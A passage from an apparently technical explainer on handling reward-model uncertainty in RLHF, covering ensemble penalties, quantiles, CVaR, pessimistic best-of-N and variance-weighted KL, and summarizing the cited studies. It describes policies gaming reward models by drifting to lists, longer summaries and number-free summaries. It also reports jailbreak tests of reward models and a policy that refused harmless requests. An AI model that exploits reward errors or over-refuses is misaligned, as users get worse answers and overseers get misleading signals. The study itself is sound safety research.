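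λ also depends on what the uncertainty estimate measures. Sun and colleagues subtract λ times the average overlap between reward distributions. They chose this measure because they found that a larger standard deviation does not always mean a more doubtful ranking, for instance when the average scores lie far apart. The overlap always lies between 0 and 1, so their λ of 10 can never deduct more than 10 points, whereas the variance has no upper limit. They tested three values. With λ = 0, the policy did about as well as one trained on an ordinary reward model. A λ of 10 gave the best results, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. These numbers cannot be compared with the 0.5 of Coste and colleagues.

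Even the definition of variance matters in small ensembles. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of reward models, while Hahami and colleagues divide by one less. Dividing by one less raises A's variance from 16 to 20, which lowers A's effective reward from −1 to −3 when λ = 0.5.

The sampling error is larger still. A variance estimated from five models has a relative error of 71%, so with a true variance of 16 and λ = 0.5, the deduction would average 8 points with a standard error of 5.7. A standard-deviation penalty of similar size would have a standard error of about 2.7, because the relative error of a standard deviation is roughly half as large. More training does not average this error away, since the same five models score every answer. For some kinds of answers, the five scores will be close together by chance, and a policy that maximizes the penalized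 reward will tend to produce those answers.

A developer can choose λ less arbitrarily by measuring, before training, how much answers to the same prompt typically differ in mean reward and in uncertainty. Dividing the first difference by the second gives roughly the λ at which the penalty would cancel a typical lead in mean reward. A λ of 0.5 would be too large for a reward model if it reversed most of the rankings on prompts where raters had clearly preferred one answer.

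### When to raise uncertain rewards instead

Reversing the signs in the entropic formula gives an optimistic version, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean. For A at β = 0.5, it is about 8.9. If the plausible rewards follow a bell curve, the optimistic version equals μ + σ²/(2β) and the pessimistic version equals μ − σ²/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues derive this version without an adversary. They shift the rewards so that the highest is zero and treat e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer counts as optimal. They then average this probability over the plausible rewards and apply Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. They call the result the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness is not a concern, but it is optimal only under their definition. Averaging after taking the exponential gives extra weight to high plausible rewards, whereas the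 usual training objective averages the rewards first and so uses the plain mean.

Raising uncertain rewards makes sense when people will judge the policy's answers. If the four agreeing models are right, A is worth 9 and B only 6, but a pessimistic policy would keep writing B, and nobody would compare the two. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes an algorithm that raises uncertain rewards. In each round, the current policy writes one answer, the previous policy writes another, and a rater chooses between them. The algorithm refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, adds a bonus that depends on uncertainty, and sets the next policy to the optimum for the raised reward. If raters dislike an answer that the bonus favoured, the next fit lowers its score, so the mistake wastes only a few comparisons.

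*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonus designs can fail to produce optimistic exploration when the objective includes a KL penalty. It proposes a condition under which the bonus pushes the policy towards rarely sampled answers, and the method doesn't compute an uncertainty estimate.

Adding a bonus for uncertainty increases overoptimization when the reward model is frozen, because no new judgements arrive to correct a mistaken bonus. The same developer may need a bonus while collecting comparisons and a penalty when training the policy for release.

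### Lower quantiles

For a bell curve, using a lower quantile is equivalent to using the standard-deviation rule. The 5% quantile lies 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, and the 1% quantile lies 2.33 below. Quantiles are useful in their own right when the distribution is lopsided or has two peaks, but a small ensemble has too few models to estimate them. With five reward models, every quantile below 20% is the lowest of the five rewards. For A, moving the level from 19% to 21% raises the effective reward from −1 to 9.

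*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the best-known work on quantiles in RLHF, trains a reward model to predict a whole distribution of rewards. The distribution is meant to capture what the paper calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not see, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. The paper states that its distributions do not represent uncertainty from limited data, so their quantiles guard against rater disagreement but not against that uncertainty.

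They also prove that hidden context distorts the ordinary score. Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average probability of being preferred to an alternative, a voting rule called the Borda count, rather than by average benefit. In their example, a college admissions chatbot asks users whether they want information about grants for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% gain 10, the average benefit is +1.2. But 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the reward model learns to give answers that include it a lower score.

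Siththaranjan and colleagues built two kinds of distributional model. One predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and computes the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b as:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical model assigns probabilities to evenly spaced reward values, so it can represent two separate peaks.

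The researchers tested the models on a dataset in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models were not given the instruction behind each comparison. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce content it should refuse. For each jailbreak, the researchers paired a safe answer with a harmful one and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

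| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

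Replacing the categorical model's average with its 1% quantile cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. The ordinary model trained on both kinds of data is a fairer baseline. Its rate was 25.1%, so the improvement over standard practice is about 12 percentage points, with accuracy 2 points lower. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the safe one because it was more helpful, but it also had a larger spread because the two instructions conflicted, so its lower quantile fell below the safe answer's.

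The case study did not train a policy, so this jailbreak rate only measures which answers the reward model scores higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected a chatbot trained on such scores to give the higher-scoring answers, but a policy can produce answers unlike either answer in a test pair. The 1% quantile may be inaccurate for those answers, because the reward model does not necessarily predict a wide distribution for an unfamiliar answer.

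Dorka (2024) trained policies in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. Dorka's reward model estimates 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. The training penalties for predicting too high and too low depend on the quantile. For the 5% quantile, predicting too high is penalized 19 times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount, so the best prediction has only 5% of the ratings below it. A separate network assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt, and the model uses those weights to average the attributes' quantiles.

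Averaging quantiles across attributes gives the correct distribution of the weighted sum only if the attributes rise and fall together. If raters who find an answer unhelpful tend to find it safe, the two scores partly offset each other, and the averaged quantiles overstate the risk of a low reward. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Dorka set out to model disagreement among raters rather than the reward model's own uncertainty.

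Dorka trained the policy on the average of −e^(−λr) over the predicted quantiles, rather than on a single quantile. The parameter λ controls the emphasis on low rewards. This average ranks answers in the same order as the entropic formula with β = 1/λ, because the formula is an increasing function of it, but the differences between answers change in size. With λ = 2, two answers whose rewards are known to be 6 and 9 both receive almost zero, so training barely favors the better one. Taking the logarithm, as Hahami and colleagues do, restores the 3-point difference. The flattening is milder for Dorka's attribute ratings, which ran from 0 to 1. Dorka's risk-averse policy achieved higher lower-tail quantiles than a policy trained on the average reward, with a similar average reward, although the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the evaluation.

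For distributions with very long tails, where the entropic formula becomes unstable, Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages a chosen fraction of the plausible rewards, starting from the worst. Unlike a quantile, CVaR changes gradually as the fraction changes. For A, it is −1 over the worst 20% of the scores, 4 over the worst 40% and 7 over all of them. B overtakes A when the fraction is below two thirds. Developers should check which cases a published CVaR method averages over, because some methods use different ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes risk-averse training that uses the worst fraction of a policy's responses, not the worst plausible rewards for one response.

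## Training and selecting with lowered rewards: results and failures

A rule for lowering uncertain rewards has to keep working through thousands of training updates, each of which moves the policy towards whatever the rule scores highly. In experiments where a large reward model stood in for human raters, such rules nearly eliminated overoptimization. They helped much less with real human preferences, where all the reward models in an ensemble could make the same mistake.

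### The training procedure

For each prompt, the policy writes an answer and every reward model in the ensemble scores it. The developer then centres the scores by subtracting each model's average over several answers to the prompt, unless the centring term in the training loss has already removed the arbitrary constants. The chosen formula combines the centred scores into an effective reward. The developer subtracts the KL penalty last because it depends on the policy and the reference model but not on the ensemble.

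In the earlier example, answer A's five scores have a mean of 7 and a variance of 16. If the scores are already centred, the variance rule with λ = 0.1 gives A a reward of 7 − 0.1 × 16 = 5.4, which is below B's 6. If the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for A to the reference model's is 20, a KL coefficient of 0.01 subtracts another 0.2, so the reinforcement learning algorithm receives 5.2.

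Training pushes the effective reward up whether or not the answers improve, so to detect overoptimization the developer needs a separate evaluator, such as a larger reward model or a language model prompted to compare answers. At regular checkpoints, the evaluator scores a sample of the policy's answers, and the developer records these scores alongside the effective reward, the spread across the ensemble and the KL divergence. Overoptimization begins where the evaluator's score starts to fall while the effective reward keeps rising.

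### Results with a simulated rater

Coste and colleagues carried out the founding study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a method from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models. It later scores the policy's answers, and those scores count as the true reward.

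The gold model had 7 billion parameters. The policy was an open Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

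The experiments used best-of-N sampling with N as high as 12,500, where the KL divergence from the original policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, is about 8.4. At that N, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models achieved gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimization, while selecting by the minimum or the variance rule did not. The 75% figure somewhat overstates the ensembles' advantage because it compares results at the largest N, where overoptimization had done the most damage, and a developer with a single reward model could have stopped at a smaller N.

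Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. With no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was markedly worse. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including good ones, but it can be small if an uncertainty penalty already discourages the departures whose rewards are uncertain.

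With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This suggests that the penalty kept the policy among answers on which the reward models agreed. Four or five reward models were enough, as three did noticeably worse and the fifth added little. The benefit persisted with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy.

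Coste and colleagues reversed randomly chosen labels in their simulation, which was favourable to ensembles because the errors did not favour any style of answer. Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn the same bias.

### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons of summaries and of chatbot replies. To vary how much the members of an ensemble had in common, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. A "fine-tuning ensemble" is five reward models built on the same pretrained network, as in the work of Coste and colleagues, while a "pretraining ensemble" is five reward models each built on a different pretrained network.

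The table shows how often the best-of-N answer beat an ordinary answer from the same policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. The reward models that chose the best-of-N answers had 3 billion parameters, and N was 64 for summaries and 32 for chatbot replies.

| Rule | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Replies, pretraining ensemble | Replies, fine-tuning ensemble |
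|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Average single reward model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members were only fine-tuned separately. The plain mean worked best except for summaries with smaller reward models, where the conservative rules came out slightly ahead. With 220 million parameters, for example, subtracting a standard deviation raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors rather than from the penalty.

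Reward models detect more of each other's overestimates when they are pretrained separately. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models built on the same pretrained network scored those choices 2.63, and models built on other networks scored them 2.35. Fine-tuning ensembles therefore miss more than half of the overestimate that models built on other networks detect.

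The limits of the uncertainty penalty were clearer in reinforcement learning. In the summary task with 220-million-parameter reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01. The evaluator's score for a policy trained on a single reward model fell from −0.40 to −1.78. With the mean of a pretraining ensemble, it fell from −0.37 to −0.82. With one standard deviation subtracted from that mean, it still fell, from −0.33 to −0.96. They tested only that multiple, and a larger one might have done better, but this result is much less encouraging than that of Coste and colleagues.

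Even these results may be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was checking. It could therefore share their errors and give high scores to a policy that exploits them. To check this, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to choose between answers. Its choices still favoured the ensembles, but they revealed more overoptimization in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

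### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained policies' answers with the preference data to find the exploits behind these declines. Only about 8% of the chatbot replies in that data were lists, and raters did not choose lists more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning on the pretraining ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's replies were lists. For three of the five reward models, a policy trained on that model alone produced lists about as often.

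In the summary task, raters had slightly preferred longer summaries. The policy exaggerated this preference, writing summaries twice as long and copying twice as much text from the original post. In a third task, the reward models checked whether summaries of news articles were factually consistent with the articles. The policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded this strategy, and ensembles helped little on the task.

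The list experiment used the mean of the five models' rewards, so it does not show how well a penalty would have worked. Policies trained on two of the five models drifted less towards lists, so using the minimum reward might have limited that exploit. It would have done less to limit length, which grew substantially under both the ensemble and its individual members.

An error that all the reward models make equally creates no spread, so no penalty based on disagreement can correct it. Partial disagreement may not be enough either. Suppose that five reward models add 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 points for each extra item in a list, although people stop wanting more after the third. The mean rises by 0.5 points per item and the standard deviation by only 0.07. With k = 2, the effective reward still rises by about 0.36 points per item, so the policy keeps adding items. The spread grows with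 the length of the list, but too slowly to offset the rising mean, because all five models favor extra items and differ only in how much.

The variance rule would eventually stop the policy from increasing the number of items, because variance grows with the square of that number. But with λ = 0.5, the effective reward in this example does not peak until 100 items.

Reward models in an ensemble often extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from that boundary, toward answers where all the models extend the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to have the same weakness and recommend estimates that explicitly measure how far an answer is from the training data.

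A developer can also make the ensemble more varied by building its members from different pretrained language models. Pretraining several large models for this purpose would be very expensive, but using models that different organizations have already pretrained would be cheaper. This would not remove biases that come from the human comparisons, because every member still learns from them.

### Diverse adapters

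In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to get more variety out of a single pretrained network by training an ensemble of five LoRA adapters with a loss term that encourages the adapters to differ. To compute the term, they stacked one of the two narrow matrices from each adapter into a tall matrix. The term favors a high ratio of this matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

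The stacked matrix of five rank-16 adapters has rank 16 if the adapters are identical and rank 80 if they are fully independent. When all the nonzero singular values are equal, the ratio is the square root of the rank, so it rises from 4 for identical adapters to about 8.9 for fully independent ones. Computing the singular values adds to the training time.

The method's adapters amounted to only 1.25% of the parameters of Llama2-7B and 4.53% of those of a 350-million-parameter model. With Llama2-7B, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 72.0% for the diverse ones. Accuracy barely changed with the smaller model.

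The more important difference appeared during policy training. The spread across ordinary adapters rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, which made it hard to tell good answers from those of overoptimized policies at divergences of 50 to 100. The spread across diverse adapters rose gradually over the whole range, so a penalty based on it could distinguish good answers from overoptimized ones.

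Zhai and colleagues take the difference between an answer's standard deviation and the average standard deviation over all answers so far, and subtract a multiple of it from the mean score, so an answer with below-average uncertainty gets a small bonus. They keep the KL penalty as a separate loss so that the terms do not interfere. They add the uncertainty penalty because the usual KL penalty can fail on individual answers. If the policy writes a bad answer half as often as the reference model does, the log of the ratio is −0.69, and the KL term raises that answer's reward by 0.69β.

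In a summarization task with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, policies trained on the mean of the diverse ensemble clearly overoptimized. Adding the penalty eliminated the problem across four random seeds. The penalized policy scored lower on its own reward models but higher on the gold model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also discourage good answers that differ only slightly from the training data.

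The results call for caution because the comparison loss applies to the average of the five scores. The data therefore do not fix each adapter's scores separately, and the diversity term partly determines how much the adapters disagree. The gold model also relabelled the summary data, so the data lack the systematic human errors that made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues fail. Although the adapters differ, they may still share what their common network learned in pretraining.

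### A penalty based on overlapping distributions

Sun and colleagues do without an ensemble. With their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, the penalty is a multiple of the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. For two answers with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the overlap is:

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

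During training, the system stores the distributions of up to a million recent answers and averages the new answer's overlap with all of them.

Sun and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with those of the much larger GPT-4o. Before training, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

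| Reward used in training | Step with the best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five − 0.5 · variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Overlap penalty, λ = 10 | 960 | 54.7% |

All three ensemble rules delayed the decline, but only the minimum produced a better policy than the single reward model, and only by about one point. The large gains that Coste and colleagues found did not appear in this larger setup. The overlap penalty did better on both measures. Most of its advantage appears to come from the penalty, since setting λ to zero gave results close to those of an ordinary reward model. Penalizing σ directly worked less well. In Sun and colleagues' examples, the policy trained on a single reward model refused harmless requests, while the penalized one answered them.

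Deducting reward for overlap favors answers that score far from the rest, a weakness that this experiment may not have exposed. If every σ is 1, two answers whose means are 1 point apart have an overlap of 0.88, and two whose means are 6 points apart have an overlap of 0.01. With λ = 10, the deductions are about 8.8 and 0.1. An exploit that scores far above all other answers would therefore keep almost all of its reward, while ordinary answers would lose most of theirs. A developer using this method should inspect the highest-scoring answers individually.

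### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling keeps the reward model in use after training, so the developer can apply a penalty without retraining the policy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize answers according to how unfamiliar they are, much as Eisenstein and colleagues had recommended. Their method reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicts badly.

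The method uses a single frozen reward model and a second, smaller network that learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The smaller network trains on ordinary answers written by the policy and needs no human labels. Its predictions are accurate on familiar kinds of answers but tend to be poor on unusual ones, so the squared prediction error serves as the penalty. The system samples N answers, subtracts a multiple of the error from each reward, and returns the answer with the highest result.

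Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST, an open reward model. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). Each problem has a known answer, so they could measure true quality directly. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K training problems. Each table cell gives the accuracy at the best N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

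| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, no reward | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by about three points and eliminated most of the decline. Without the penalty, a long, wrong answer that worked through the problem step by step and ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. A short, correct answer to another problem rose from 976th to first.

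On the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best. The prediction error still helped there, but mainly by replacing a reward model that had become useless. It measures how unfamiliar an answer is rather than doubt about the reward, which an ensemble's spread is meant to measure. A correct answer that takes an unusual route therefore loses reward, while an exploit the policy already uses can look familiar and keep its reward, because the predictor learned from the policy's own answers.

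The predictor's target and size both affected the results. When the predictor imitated a randomly initialized network, as in an older version of the technique, accuracy at N = 512 was never above 75%, compared with 81% when it imitated the reward model's own representation. Larger predictors imitated that representation more closely but selected worse answers, because their predictions were accurate even on unusual answers, so a low training loss is not a good reason to choose a predictor.

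### Theory of pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how much harm a large N can do. Best-of-N is at most N times as likely as the policy to return any given answer. So if the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on answers sampled from the policy, it is at most Nε² on the answers best-of-N selects, and the average error on those answers is at most ε√N. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound on average error is 0.1 for N = 4 and 0.5 for N = 100. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε√N.

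A small N can also fail, because the sample may contain no good answer. Even with the best possible N, the shortfall in true reward can be as large as about ε^(2/3), while the smallest shortfall any method can achieve is of order ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Their alternative draws an answer at random, using weights, instead of always returning the one with the highest reward. An answer with reward r gets a weight of max(r − c, 0)/β, where β sets the degree of caution and the constant c makes the average weight equal to 1. Suppose the policy writes four answers equally often and their rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.2, c is 0.35, and the system returns the best answer 69% of the time and the next best 31% of the time. With β = 1, the four probabilities are 35%, 27.5%, 20% and 17.5%. Drawing more samples only makes these probabilities more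 accurate, so raising N no longer makes the system exploit more of the reward model's errors. In tests on GSM8K, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε, which a developer can only estimate.

The method limits how far selection can favour any answer, but it does not estimate the uncertainty of particular answers. Yu and colleagues criticize it as too conservative because it treats a rare answer the same way whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. The KL penalty has the same limitation.

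Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion about best-of-N because they measure how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one, rather than its average reward. Under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the weighted draw of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than the simpler method Sriraman and Block propose. Much of the difference arises because a rare disastrous answer can sharply lower the average reward but counts as only one loss in a win rate. The optimality result is therefore little reassurance for developers who worry about such answers.

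Best-of-N still overoptimizes under this measure when N is too large. The remedy that Sriraman and Block propose is to return a random answer from the top N/M by score. With N = 512 and M = 16, the system chooses at random among the best 32. Their bound on the shortfall, up to constants, is:

Mε + 1/N + coverage term

Here ε is the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. The coverage term measures how much of the target policy lies beyond what M samples could imitate. N appears only in a term that shrinks as N grows, so extra samples do not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee is still loose for realistic reward models. If one pair in ten is ranked wrongly, Mε reaches 1 at M = 10, and the bound then rules nothing out because a win rate can never fall short by more than 1.

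All of these methods require a developer to decide how strongly to select. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this choice easier for a family of methods that includes best-of-N. It lists four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. When it rises and then falls, it has a single peak, so a developer can increase N in steps on held-out prompts and stop when a separate evaluator's score starts to fall. The BigBench-Hard results suggest that the best N for one set of prompts may be too large for another.

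### Diagnosing a penalty that fails

The evaluator's score falls both when λ is too low and when the reward models share an error, so the score alone is not enough to identify the fault. The spread across the ensemble helps tell the two cases apart. Simple statistics of the answers, such as their length or the share that are lists, can reveal an exploit that both the reward models and the evaluator miss.

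| Fault | Effective reward | Spread across the ensemble | Evaluator and answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty too weak | Rises | Grows substantially | Evaluator's score rises, then falls | Raise λ or add a small KL penalty |
| Penalty too strong | Barely rises, or is unstable | Stays low or shrinks | Evaluator's score hardly improves, and answers stay close to the reference model's | Lower λ, after checking that the scores are centred |
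| Reward models share an error | Rises | Stays flat, or grows much more slowly than the reward | Evaluator's score falls, and length or format moves far outside the range in the preference data | Collect judgements of the new answers, add differently pretrained models or penalize unfamiliar answers |
| Evaluator shares the error too | Rises | Stays flat | Evaluator's score rises, but length or format drifts and people prefer earlier checkpoints | Replace the evaluator with people or with a model trained on other data |

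## Weighting updates by uncertainty and sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

An uncertainty penalty lowers an answer's reward, so it can teach a policy to avoid an answer that is probably good. A developer can instead keep the reward unchanged and let uncertain scores change the policy less than well-supported ones. If an answer's score is very uncertain, the policy keeps producing that answer about as often as the reference model does. The developer can also replace the uncertain score with a verdict from a slower but more accurate judge.

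Penalties and weights differ most for uncertain answers with low scores. Suppose an answer has a mean reward of 3 and a variance of 16, while other answers to the same prompt score about 6. A penalty pushes the policy further from the answer, although the reward model may have underrated it. A weight keeps the answer closer to its original probability.

### A KL penalty weighted by variance

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* puts the weight into the KL penalty, multiplying each answer's term by the variance of its reward:

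maximize E[R(x, y)] − β · E[σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

R is the estimated reward, such as the mean of an ensemble, and σ² is its variance. If σ² is 1 for every answer, this is the ordinary objective. The paper gives the optimal policy as:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y)))

The proof divides the whole objective by βσ². This turns the weighted penalty into an ordinary KL penalty and the reward into R/(βσ²), so the usual formula for the ideal policy applies. But σ² differs between answers, and dividing by it inside the average changes the objective. The formula is exact for a policy that maximizes R/σ² under an ordinary KL penalty. For the weighted objective itself, setting the derivative to zero gives:

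π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − m(x)) / (βσ²(x, y)) − 1)

Here m(x) is a baseline for the prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. The baseline matters because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Suppose answer A has a mean of 7 and a variance of 16, and answer B has a mean of 6 and a variance raised from zero to 1 to keep the ratio finite. With β = 1 and no baseline, the ratios are 0.44 for A and 6 for B, and the policy writes B more than 99% of the time. Subtracting 10 from both rewards leaves the preferences unchanged, but the ratios become −0.19 and −4, and the policy writes A 98% of the time.

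Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a fuller version of the same work, solve this problem by centring the rewards first:

S(x, y) = (R(x, y) − c(x)) / σ²(x, y)

The baseline c(x) is the average reward for the prompt, with each answer weighted by 1/σ². For A and B it is about 6.06, which gives scores of +0.06 and −0.06. With β = 1, the ideal policy then writes A 53% of the time, compared with 73% when training ignores the variance. A remains the more likely answer, but training barely changes the policy. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would reduce A's share to less than 1%.

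### The three-armed bandit

A simple example of the benefit of weighting is a bandit problem, where a policy repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, with uncertain rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses three arms and a starting policy that chooses each equally often. Arm 1 has the lowest true reward, but its estimate is so noisy that it often looks like the best. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of reward estimates and computed a new policy from each. The new policy was worse than the starting policy 39% of the time when they ignored the variances of the estimates, but only 0.15% of the time when they included them.

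A simple example with three arms reproduces both results almost exactly for small policy updates. The arms' true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the standard deviations of their estimates are 3.6, 0.12 and 0.12. Without weights, each arm's probability changes in proportion to how far its estimate lies from the average, so the update does harm whenever arm 1's estimate exceeds arm 3's. This happens 39% of the time, because arm 3's true reward is only 1 point higher while the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 3.6.

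With weights of 1/σ², arm 1's estimate gets 1/900 of the weight of each of the others, and its probability hardly changes. Whether the update helps depends almost entirely on whether the estimates rank arm 3 above arm 2. Arm 3 is better by 0.5 points, and the difference between those two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.17, so the update does harm about 0.16% of the time.

### What shared errors do to the guarantee

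*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* also proves that a weighted policy is never more likely than an unweighted one to do worse than the reference policy. The theorem applies when training limits the squared changes in the answers' probabilities instead of using a KL penalty. It assumes that each reward estimate equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise that has a known variance and is independent across answers.

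Errors in real reward models often affect many answers at once. If 100 answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the answers are all lists and the reward model overrates lists, the average error can be as large as a single answer's.

An uncertainty penalty doesn't correct an error that every model in an ensemble shares, but dividing by the variance is worse because a small variance amplifies the error. If all the models overrate lists by 2 points and their variance is 0.25, the error adds 8 points to the weighted score. A developer should therefore set a minimum variance so that close agreement among the models cannot give an answer an extreme weight.

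In their fuller version, Banerjee and colleagues allow correlated errors. They prove that, among small updates, a constraint weighted by the full covariance matrix has the lowest chance of making the policy worse. But their experiments use only the individual variances, because they have no estimate of the correlations between answers.

Their simulations also show a problem with the KL penalty. With 100 arms and a strongly uneven reference policy, the ordinary KL penalty made the policy worse 41% of the time, and weighting it by variance reduced that only to 37%. A plain limit on squared changes made the policy worse 19% of the time, or 6% with variance weights. A KL penalty allows larger changes to answers that are already probable, so errors in a few common answers can dominate the update. Language models also have very uneven probabilities, but Banerjee and colleagues explain that the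 squared limit is unusable for whole answers because their probabilities are too small for the computer to represent.

### Language-model results for variance weighting

The first experiments in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the ten-head Gemma ensemble. The researchers trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with the ordinary one, and adjusted the KL coefficients so that both groups moved a similar distance from the reference model. A larger reward model served as the true reward. The average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.34 with weights and 0.31 without, but weighting reduced the variance between policies from 0.076 to 0.012 and the estimated chance of ending below the reference policy from 29% to 5%.

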